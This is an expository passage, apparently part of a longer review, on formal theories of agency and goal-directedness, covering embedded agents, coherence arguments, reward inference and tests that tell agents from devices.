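With effort measured in seconds, the careful mail-sorting program scores 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and the quick one scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. A trivial program that drops every letter into the same bin takes a hundredth of a second and is right for one letter in fifty, so it scores 0.02/0.01 = 2 and beats both. If it took a thousandth of a second, it would score 20. Any agent with positive Q can score arbitrarily high if it uses little enough effort, even if it succeeds only occasionally.

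Another flaw in the formula is that it multiplies average success by the average of 1/Q instead of pairing each success with the effort it took. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each letter and either reads it carefully or drops it into the usual bin. It is right 51% of the time, and its average value of 1/Q is about 50, so it scores about 25.5, far more than either the careful or the trivial program. If each success were paired with its own effort, the coin-tossing program would score about 1.1, midway between the other two programs' scores.

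Dividing by effort makes sense when tasks are unlimited and failure does no harm. The trivial program then sorts 100 letters a second and gets two right, which is more correct letters per second than the other programs achieve. But losing the other 98 letters would be unacceptable in practice, and most goals can't be attempted a hundred times a second. Subtracting a penalty for effort avoids favouring the trivial program. With a penalty of 0.1 per second, its net score is only 0.019. However, someone must decide how much utility a second of computation is worth.

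Goertzel also suggests treating success and resource use as separate objectives to balance, for example by Pareto optimality, which here compares agents across objectives instead of environments. The trivial program then no longer beats the careful one, but neither ranks above the other, because the careful program succeeds more often and takes longer.

### An agent inside its environment

Both proposals still place the agent's program outside the world it acts on. A real computer is part of that world, and someone can unplug it or overwrite its memory. Orseau and Ring argued in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent that doesn't recognise this may take serious risks with its own hardware. They removed the separation in two steps. First, they put the agent's code and memory in the environment, so that the agent proposes its next program but the environment determines which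 program it gets. Then they made the environment run the program as well, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

The quantity they maximise is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ.

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, including its code and memory, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility u is between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The ideal agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁). Without the length limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the initial program, which may grow later if the environment allows it.

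Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The current states of a cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's next state. The agent is a square of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart.

Suppose the steps after the start have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A passive agent of 400 cells loses its heart at the third step in all possible surroundings, so its value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. An agent of 900 cells dodges the gliders in nine out of ten possible surroundings and then survives for ever, so its value is 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.975. If the designer can set only 400 cells and no agent of that size does better, the passive agent is ideal and has no regret, even though it dies at the third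 step.

This formula has no separate actions or observations. After the first step, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear, and πₜ is then only the region that the utility function evaluates, which may be the whole environment. It then makes no sense to ask how the same policy would have done in a different environment at a later step, because the environment has helped determine the policy. Competence is still well defined for the initial program. According to Orseau and Ring, the only real choice is made by whoever writes that program, and the programmers are also part of the environment.

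The formula covers limits on computation, damage and death without a separate rule for each, but it does not specify ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior adjusted by what people know about the actual universe, which brings back the dependence on a reference machine. They point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent, some environment detects its code and always gives it 0, while always giving every other agent 1.

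An agent embedded in its environment can sometimes still be treated as a policy separate from that environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as an automaton simulated by an environment such as the Game of Life. If the cells outside the automaton's memory that can affect that memory over a fixed number of steps are exactly its input cells, the automaton is equivalent to a policy acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. The condition fails if other cells can directly overwrite the memory.

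Lewandowski and colleagues also change what counts as ideal performance. An agent inside such an environment always has less capacity than the environment, however large the agent is. They propose an objective called *interactivity*, which rewards complex future behaviour that the agent can predict from its past experience. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this objective. A fixed policy therefore need not be ideal for a limited agent, if one accepts interactivity as the goal.

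### Agents that predict themselves

When an agent is part of the world, other agents may also be predicting what it will do. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proposed *embedded universal predictive intelligence* to address this. AIXI has beliefs about environments and treats its own policy as separate from them. The new agent instead has beliefs about *universes*, each of which specifies both the environment and the agent's own behaviour. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs after both.

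This matters when two copies of a program play a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that regards the other's choice as independent of its own expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability 0.8 to universes in which the other player makes the same choice and 0.2 to universes in which the other tosses a coin, and that its own choice doesn't change these probabilities. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. The agent therefore cooperates, as it would whenever it gave the universes with matching choices a total probability above one third.

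This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, counting what the action is evidence for as well as what it causes. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it allows this kind of cooperation and fits the way current AI models predict sequences, though neither reason establishes which rule is correct.

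The main results require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. To plan, the agent must also give positive probability to every possible history. With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions almost surely converge to the actual universe's probabilities, both for its own behaviour and for everyone else's. Several such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others' choices.

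When two AIXI agents interact, each lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the other correctly. This happens because AIXI is uncomputable in a way that keeps it out of its own hypotheses. Adding each agent's policy to the other's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because it changes both agents' beliefs. Their best policies can then change too, and the new policies may again be missing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists that avoids this regress. Their *reflective universal inductor* can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

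The ideal that replaces AIXI is an agent whose prior covers all computable universes and some others, with more weight on simpler ones. The agent responds optimally to its beliefs about the universe it is in. Unlike AIXI, it can include itself and similar agents in those beliefs. But which universes count as simpler still depends on the choice of reference machine. The convergence result also covers only the history that occurs, so the agent may remain wrong about actions it never tries, as a dogmatic AIXI does.

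Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and uses its model of itself to predict what it will do after that. As the agent learns to predict its own planning, each plan effectively looks further ahead. Under additional assumptions, the agent converges to planning with no limit on how far ahead it looks. Planning only a few steps at a time reduces the search at each step, but the universal version still relies on a predictor that no computer can run. A designer still has to look for the best program that a particular machine can run.

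## Why every behaviour is optimal for some goal

Every score discussed so far needs a stated goal. An observer who knows only an agent's behaviour cannot identify its goal by finding one that makes the behaviour optimal, because such a goal always exists.

### The trivial construction

A mouse that always steps left, wherever the cheese is, maximises expected utility if utility is 1 for every history this mouse could produce and 0 for every other. Of the four possible histories, the two with a left step get 1 and the two with a right step get 0. The left-stepping mouse therefore has an expected utility of 1. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese gets 0.5, the same as a mouse that steps at random. On the normalised scale, the left-stepping mouse scores 1 and the mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.

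The same construction works for any policy π. Let

U(h) = 1 if π gives every action in h a positive probability at the point where it occurs, and 0 otherwise.

In every environment, π produces only histories with utility 1. No policy can do better, because U never exceeds 1, so π is optimal.

The construction is even less informative for random policies. The mouse that steps towards the cheese four times in five could produce all four histories, so they all get utility 1 and every policy is optimal.

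An observer can also explain behaviour by changing the beliefs they attribute to the agent while keeping the goal fixed. Suppose the left-stepping mouse values getting cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, and is certain that a cat waits on the right, which it values at −10. When it sees cheese on the right, it expects −1 from stepping left and −10 from stepping right, so it steps left. Because it never steps right, it never finds out that there is no cat. Leike and Hutter use the same kind of threat in their dogmatic priors to make AIXI follow a chosen policy. Here the observer invents the threat afterwards to explain a policy the mouse already has, and can't tell from the mouse's steps whether it likes going left or fears a cat on the right.

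### Coherence arguments

The construction became important in a debate about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. A *coherence argument* starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps they hold the fruit they started with and are three cents poorer. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that preferences meeting certain consistency conditions rank options by expected utility. Some writers inferred that an advanced AI would avoid such losses, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore be goal-directed.

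In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. The research group AI Impacts sets out his argument in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Coherence excludes no behaviour, because an agent could have a utility function that ranks the history it produced above all others. Even the fruit-swapper is coherent if they value a life of swapping fruit. Since some behaviour isn't goal-directed, coherence doesn't imply goal-directedness.

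Shah discussed a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator drives its motors. An observer can describe it as maximising a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. A machine trying to twitch as much as possible might protect its motors or gather spare parts, but this robot does neither. If it breaks down, the observer can switch to a utility function that favours twitching up to that moment and lying still afterwards. The observer can always find a utility function that fits the robot's behaviour so far, but this does not help predict what the robot will do next.

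Critics mostly accepted the logic and disputed how much followed from it. One reply is that the construction depends on letting utility attach to every step. The blog post *a simple toy coherence theorem* gives value only to the final state, and coherence then does rule out some behaviour. Suppose a building has two prize rooms, both reachable from the front door and from the side door, and a visitor goes to room A from the front and to room B from the side. If only the final room counts, the first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A, so both can be optimal only if the rooms are worth the same. But if the route may count too, a bonus for walking straight ahead can make both choices optimal even if the rooms differ in value.

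The left-stepping mouse is a similar case. If the goal can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, its policy is optimal only when having cheese is worth the same as not having it. If the goal can also depend on the square where the mouse ends up, "be on the left" makes the policy optimal. Shah made this point in reply to his critics. Limiting goals to states of the world doesn't help much unless the states include only the coarse features that people care about, and that restriction comes from intuition rather than from the theorems.

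Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that pressure towards coherence may push agents away from behaviour that coherence arguments permit. Shah's construction doesn't refute this claim about how agents tend to change, because it concerns only what is logically possible. But showing that the tendency exists requires some view of which utility functions agents are likely to end up with, and coherence alone doesn't provide one. Shah originally wrote in the title that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behaviour, but the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists the title with "do not entail", which is easier to reconcile with Grace's position.

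Both sides agreed to some extent that simplicity matters. Shah expected that an agent built to maximise an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. One reader added that no physical machine could store a separate arbitrary response to every possible history, so real behaviour must have some shorter description. These points do not by themselves show that the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour will reveal its goal.

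### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity isn't enough when the agent may make mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner picks the best policy for any reward, and a flawed one has biases or blind spots. The observer sees only the result, p(R) = π. Several pairs fit the mouse that steps towards the cheese four times in five:

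| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | Takes the better step 80% of the time |
| Avoiding the cheese | Takes the worse step 80% of the time |
| None | Steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, whatever the reward |

The third planner ignores the reward it is given, so it can be paired with any reward. Observing the mouse for longer can't show which planner-reward pair is correct, because every pair produces the same behaviour in every situation.

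A preference for short descriptions doesn't pick out the sensible pair of planner and reward either. Suppose the shortest program for some animal's policy has 1,000 bits. A short fixed program can recover the policy from any pair that produces it by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. A planner that always follows this policy, paired with no reward, takes only a few bits more than 1,000, so it is almost as short as any pair could be. The same is true of the trivial construction, which pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward for following exactly this policy.

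The pair that describes the animal's real desires and real errors may well be longer, because it records which actions are errors, information the policy doesn't contain. Even if this pair were the shortest, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input would add only a few bits. An animal that wants food and usually succeeds in getting it would then be about as simple to describe as one that hates food and usually fails to avoid it.

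The figure of "a few bits" depends on the reference machine. Someone could choose a programming language in which the perverse pairs have long descriptions, but they would be choosing it to get the answer they already thought right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about how the agent's behaviour relates to its preferences, and that the behaviour itself can't supply them. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard machine-learning approach to inferring rewards from behaviour, usually also assumes that the environment is known.

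### Teleo-environments

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which combinations of beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system, rather than trying to find its one true goal. They leave open whether the system really has beliefs or goals. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

They model the system as a *transducer*, which gives a probability for each possible output and, once it has produced an output and received an input, turns into another transducer. For example, a mouse that always steps left turns into the same kind of mouse after each step. A mouse that steps left once and then always right turns into a right-stepping mouse. Written out over time, a transducer is a policy, since it gives the probability of every action after every history. The only difference from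 the earlier set-up is that the agent and environment move simultaneously, so the first action comes before the first observation.

A *teleo-environment* is a transducer connected the other way round. It takes in actions and gives out observations, together with a signal that reads either "success" or "nothing". The agent doesn't receive this signal. A policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε if it maximises

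S(π, ε) = the probability that success occurs at least once.

Successes after the first add nothing to the score. A policy with an independent 50% chance of success at each of two steps scores 0.75, while a policy that always succeeds at the first step and never again scores 1. Both policies average one success, so a measure that added up successes would rank them equally.

If π is optimal for ε, an observer may say that the system believes it is in ε and wants to succeed. These attributed beliefs may be entirely false, because the framework doesn't refer to the system's actual surroundings. The framework also doesn't separate beliefs from goals. For example, a mouse that steps left might like the left or fear a cat on the right. These two explanations correspond to different teleo-environments, and the mouse's policy is optimal for both.

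### Which behaviours a goal can single out

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation. A trivial one uses an environment they call *doom*, in which success never occurs. Every policy then has a success probability of 0, so every policy is optimal. This is too weak to explain anything, so they also ask when a policy is the *only* optimal one for some teleo-environment, which then fully specifies what the system will do. They prove that such a teleo-environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic.

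To single out the left-stepping mouse, they would put it in a test. At each step the environment gives a random observation and has a 3/4 chance of signalling success. If the mouse steps left, the test continues, and if it steps right, doom follows. The left-stepping mouse stays in the test until it succeeds, so its success probability is 1. A mouse that steps left only 80% of the time satisfies

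S = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 × S,

which gives S = 0.9375. Any other policy also falls short of 1, because it has some chance of making a wrong step before its first success. The same test works for any deterministic policy, with "steps left" replaced by "does what the policy would do".

The test must never make success certain while the agent follows the policy, because an agent that had certainly succeeded could do anything afterwards without loss. The test must also keep every observation possible. Otherwise, another policy could respond differently to an observation that never occurs and still do equally well.

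A random policy can't be the only optimal policy for a goal, because it is a mixture of other policies, at least one of which does at least as well. Suppose a mouse's first step is left with probability 0.8 and right otherwise. Its chance of success is a weighted average of the chances of two other mice, one that always steps left first and one that always steps right first, each continuing as the original would. If their chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the original's is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is worse than 0.9. If their chances are equal, the original's is the same.

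McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It means that optimal behaviour has no recognisable feature that an observer could use to test for agency. A machine that follows a huge table of actions, filled in beforehand by tossing coins, is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, just as a chess program is. This is a challenge for Orseau and colleagues, who try to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. It doesn't rule out their approach, though, because it shows only that some goal fits the behaviour, not how well that goal explains it.

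McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank interpretations, whereas Dennett held that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They doubt it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. The interpretations of a single policy can also differ greatly in kind. In the classical utility theorems, by contrast, the different representations of a person's preferences are related by fairly simple transformations, such as a change of zero and unit.

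### Beliefs that assume success has not yet come

If a system has beliefs, they should change sensibly as it learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy remains optimal after each step if the observer updates the teleo-environment by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the action, the observation and the assumption that success has not occurred. They call this *value-laden filtering*. The assumption is unusual because the agent never sees the success signal, and success may well have occurred.

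Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. At the first step it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The optimal choice is B, because in X the agent has already succeeded and A gains nothing. Choosing B gives at least one success with probability 1, while choosing A gives one with probability 0.9. An optimal agent therefore behaves as though it were sure that it was in Y, even though the ordinary Bayes' rule gives X a probability of 0.9, which favours A.

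The observer can avoid the odd update by attributing to the agent, from the start, a different teleo-environment in which it never succeeds twice. There, A has no effect in X, so an agent that updates by the ordinary rule and still thinks it is probably in X also chooses B. The two interpretations attribute different beliefs to the agent about where it is but predict the same behaviour.

The proof works by *splicing* two policies together. If another policy did better than the agent's original policy after a particular history, the agent could follow the original up to that point and then switch. This spliced policy would do better overall, so the original wouldn't be optimal. The argument holds only if the agent can carry out the spliced policy, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to.

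McGregor and colleagues illustrate the failure with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle from game theory. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second but can't remember passing any. The driver can only choose a single probability q of leaving, which applies at every exit. The probability of passing the first exit and taking the second is (1 − q)q, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at q = 1/2. Among drivers without memory, this random policy is the only optimal one, so the link between unique optimality and determinism also fails.

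Once the driver has passed one exit, the updated belief is that the next exit is the right one. A driver who leaves with probability 0.99 would now almost certainly succeed, but this driver still leaves with probability 0.5. That was the best policy open to the driver under the original belief, but it isn't optimal under the updated one.

The same problem can also arise without randomness. In another example, a machine with n memory states has to make a special opening move and then repeat each signal it receives, of which there are n kinds. Doing this perfectly takes n + 1 states. The best n-state machine is deterministic and uses one state for the opening move, which leaves it unable to repeat one kind of signal. Given its updated belief after the opening, it should mainly repeat signals, but it still can't repeat that one. An agent that makes the best possible use of limited hardware may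 therefore have no beliefs that both explain its behaviour and update in this way.

### Looking for beliefs inside the machine

McGregor and colleagues consider only outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had earlier proposed a test that also uses a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) Their system is a machine whose current state determines its output, and whose next state depends, possibly at random, on its current state and its input. The observer proposes a decision problem with hidden states and rewards, and assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

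- **Beliefs.** Whenever an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the distribution assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old distribution and using the machine's action and the input.
- **Actions.** In every internal state, the output is the optimal action for the distribution assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo give an example built from a solution by Edward Sondik, who studied such decision problems. The internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the first of two hidden states is the true one. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. Under the proposed problem, the first hidden state then has probability 0.45 at the next step. It produces input 1 with probability 0.9, and the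 second hidden state produces it with probability 0.4. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

and the machine's own update rule also moves it from 0.5 to 0.648. Input 2 would have moved it to 0.12, and a second input 2 to about 0.105, at which point the output changes to action 1.

This test can reject interpretations that outward behaviour allows. A machine with a single internal state can hold only one belief, so it fails the test for any problem in which evidence should change that belief. The test also requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes systems that only approximate it. It doesn't require the beliefs to be true, and the machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's interpretation.

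But the test still allows the trivial construction. For any deterministic machine, an observer can propose a world whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's state, with inputs arriving at random. The machine is then always certain of the hidden state, and Bayes' rule keeps it certain because the two states change together. If the reward is 1 for the machine's actual output in that state and 0 for any other, every output the machine produces is optimal. Examining the machine's internal state restricts which beliefs fit a particular decision problem, but the observer can still choose a problem that merely restates the machine.

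### Ways out

A useful definition must require more than optimality for some goal. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a rival explanation. The mechanical rule "step left" describes the left-stepping mouse at least as simply as any goal does. MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the goal may refer to. A goal that may refer only to cheese does not help predict this mouse's behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy's measure penalises complex goals, so a goal that merely spells out the policy does not raise the score.

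## Comparing a goal with a mechanical explanation

A goal can fit behaviour perfectly and still explain it worse than a simple mechanical rule does. Orseau and colleagues built a test on this idea. They call a system a *device* when an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by a utility function and assumes that it mostly acts well by that function. Any system can be described in both ways, so the observer asks which description is more probable given what the system did:

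1. List the candidate devices and give each a weight. The weighted average of their predictions is the device mixture, M_d.
2. List the candidate utility functions and give each a weight. For each one, work out the best actions in the environment. Assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and average over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. The weighted average over utility functions is the agent mixture, M_g.
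3. Give each mixture a prior probability of ½.
4. Calculate the probability that each mixture gave to the observed actions, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose an observer watches a mouse for ten trials, five with the cheese on each side. Getting the cheese is the only candidate goal. A device has one probability of stepping left when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, and all values of these probabilities are equally likely. If a single unknown probability governs n steps, and k of them go one way, then the probability of the sequence, averaged over the possible values, is 1/((n + 1) · C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n.

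If the mouse steps towards the cheese every time, the agent mixture assigns this behaviour a probability of 1/11, and the device mixture assigns it 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The odds are about 3.3 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent mixture's probability is higher because a goal covers both situations with one error rate, while the device needs a separate habit for each.

The result depends on which goals and devices the observer includes. If the mouse always steps left, it gets the cheese five times in ten. The agent mixture assigns these moves a probability of 1/2,772, so the odds are 77 to 1 in favour of a device. If the observer adds "be on the left" as a second goal with equal weight, the odds become 1.6 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the observer then adds a device that ignores the cheese, also with equal weight, the odds become 1.3 to 1 in favour of a device.

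Averaging over error rates also gives 1/11 to a mouse that always steps away from the cheese, because an error rate of 1 predicts its behaviour perfectly. The observer would then count it as an agent that wants the cheese and always errs, much like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse pairs. The problem is smaller with four possible actions, since the errors are then spread over three of them.

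### The gridworld tests

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path. A device responds only to its last action and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The candidate goals are the four balloons.

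The researchers measured each mixture's logarithmic loss on the whole path in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. A lower loss means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
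| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The odds are e raised to the difference between the two losses. For the straight path the difference is 6.85 nats, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the detour it is 11.49 nats, and the odds are about 98,000 to 1. The detour is clumsier but gets higher odds because it is longer and so provides more evidence. The probability of being an agent therefore doesn't measure how goal-directed a system is, let alone how competent.

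Neither mixture explains the random path. Guessing uniformly among the four directions loses 1.39 nats per step, or 138.6 over 100 steps, which is less than either mixture loses. But the method allows only two answers, and it gives the device a probability of 92%. Biehl and Virgo's consistency test avoids this kind of forced choice because it doesn't compare predictions.

The wall-following path is a weaker test than it looks. Orseau and colleagues argue that the triangle's apparent desire to avoid walls stops looking like agency once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That may well be true, but the only goals their agents could have were balloons. The loss of 45.55 shows that no balloon explains the path, but not how well "avoid walls" would have done as a goal.

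In another test the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture loses 64.49 nats. An agent with a single fixed goal loses 92.14, because half the path looks like a mistake whichever balloon is its goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which reduces the agent's loss to 30.30. A change at step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats to the loss, far less than the 62 nats saved here. An agent that changed its goal at every step would incur such a penalty each time, so the method can't explain an arbitrary path as a series of goal changes.

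The error rate is a crude model of imperfection because it treats mistakes as independent. A weak chess player tends to fall for the same trap repeatedly, and a device model that has learned this pattern could predict the player's moves better than an agent model with random errors. The agent model of the triangle also assumes that it knows the map perfectly. The general theory allows for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and learns, but the experiments don't include one.

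### When every program may be a device

In these tests, a goal could be a better explanation of behaviour than a device because the devices were too simple to plan a route. In the general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every computable device, weighted by the universal prior. Some of those devices plan, so the distinction between agents and devices weakens.

Suppose an *interpreter* for agents, a program of c bits, can read any utility function, plan, and output the actions that an agent with that function would take. An agent whose goal takes l bits to describe is then also a device of l + c bits. Therefore, M_d is at least 2^(−c) times M_g, whatever the system does. If c were 20, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed about a million to 1, however long we observed the system. In the gridworld, by contrast, evidence for a goal can keep growing with the length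 of the path.

An observer can use the trivial construction to redescribe any deterministic device as an agent with only a few extra bits, so the odds are similarly limited in the other direction. They therefore stay within a range that depends mainly on the lengths of two translation programs, which in turn depend on the reference machine.

Orseau and colleagues use the *speed prior* to restore the contrast. It gives less weight to programs that are long or that run for a long time, and each doubling of the running time counts roughly as one more bit of length. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner now has a much lower weight. The agent's planning, however, adds no running time, because the observer assumes that the agent knows the best action. Redescribing a slow device as an agent therefore removes its time penalty, and everything may end up looking like an agent.

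To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a utility function of l bits a weight of 2^(−2l) instead of 2^(−l), which makes each bit of a goal count twice. Suppose the interpreter takes 50 bits and its planning time counts as another 60. A goal of l bits then counts as 2l bits for the agent and at most l + 110 for the device, so the rule can favour the agent only if l is less than 110. "Reach the blue balloon" might be short enough. A person's goals might take thousands of bits to describe, and the rule would then favour the device however faithfully the person pursued them.

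Orseau and colleagues don't derive the factor of two and offer it only as an example. Their experiments used neither the universal prior nor the speed prior, so the good results in the gridworld don't support this part of the theory. They also mention a prior that depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, which would make the answer explicitly relative to the observer.

### How many goals would produce this policy

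Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They built on a proposal that Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) had made in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. Since every policy is optimal for some reward function, they ask how often a randomly chosen reward function would lead to it. They use three ways of drawing a policy at random:

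- **Uniform policy sampling** picks an action at random for every state, without any goal.
- **Uniform reward sampling** gives every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- **Uniform sparsity sampling** does the same but gives only some states or transitions a substantial reward. Xu and Rivera treat such sparse rewards as simpler goals.

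Their measure of goal-directedness is a likelihood ratio:

G(π) = P(π | the scheme that favours goals more) / P(π | the scheme that favours them less).

The numerator of the ratio is the policy's probability under either kind of reward sampling, and the denominator is usually its probability under uniform policy sampling. A ratio of 1 means the policy is equally likely under both. If we instead divide the probability under sparse rewards by the probability under uniform rewards, the ratio measures how sparse the goals behind the policy are likely to be.

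An animal with two burrows, A and B, can stay or move at each step. It has four deterministic policies: settle in A, settle in B, always stay, and always move. Uniform policy sampling gives each a probability of ¼. If each burrow has its own reward, the animal should settle in the one with the higher reward. Uniform reward sampling then gives each settling policy a probability of ½ and the others 0, so G is 2 for each settling policy and 0 for the other two.

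If rewards depend on transitions instead, moving can itself be rewarding. For an animal with a discount factor close to 1, always moving is optimal for 29% of the reward functions, and the policy's G rises to about 1.17. The same policy therefore has no goal-directedness under one way of drawing rewards and slightly more than a typical random policy under the other. "Keep moving" is a goal only if the set of possible goals includes it, as with "be on the left" for the mouse.

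In larger environments, the reward functions can't be counted directly, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies with two schemes and train a classifier to predict which scheme produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the first scheme, then by Bayes' rule G = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

The ratio has the same form as Orseau and colleagues' odds, but its mechanical explanation is much weaker because it doesn't favour simple rules. In an environment with 500 states and 6 actions, uniform policy sampling gives "always take action 1" a probability of 6⁻⁵⁰⁰, the same as any table of randomly chosen actions. Behaviour that a device explains well can therefore get a high G if some common kind of reward also leads to it. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their scheme is only a rough approximation and that Orseau and colleagues' mixture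 of devices seems more elegant.

### What the classifiers detect

Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. Half the policies were optimal for random rewards, and the other half were random. How often a policy stayed put best distinguished the two kinds, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. The optimal policies stayed put less and could reach more states. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier work showing that optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain structures.

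The result depended on this structure. When Xu and Rivera drew the transitions at random instead, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to distinguish them by. They also failed to build a classifier that separated sparse from uniform rewards in the small environments. Xu, Ngo and Soto had already run into the same difficulty and called their model "somewhat hacky and inelegant".

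The next environment was Taxi, a standard simulation in which a driver picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. The researchers could no longer calculate optimal policies, so they trained drivers on random rewards. The classifiers learned to tell the training schemes apart, but this didn't show that they had learned to recognise goals. One check was to change 70 to 80 of competent drivers' actions so that they got stuck in loops. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), an earlier report on Taxi that used a slightly different sparse scheme, found that the classifiers rated these scrambled drivers lower, which matched intuition. In Xu and Rivera's later test, the scrambled drivers got roughly the same ratings as the originals.

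The scrambling was based on a stricter idea of coherence from John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment. His test is whether a policy fits any assignment of values to states when no step has an immediate payoff. A reader of *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* gives the example of a policy that moves from A to B and from B to A when it could stay put each time. The first move implies that B is worth more than A, and the second implies the opposite. The test rules out the animal that always moves between its burrows, but it also rules out goals that consist in doing something at every step.

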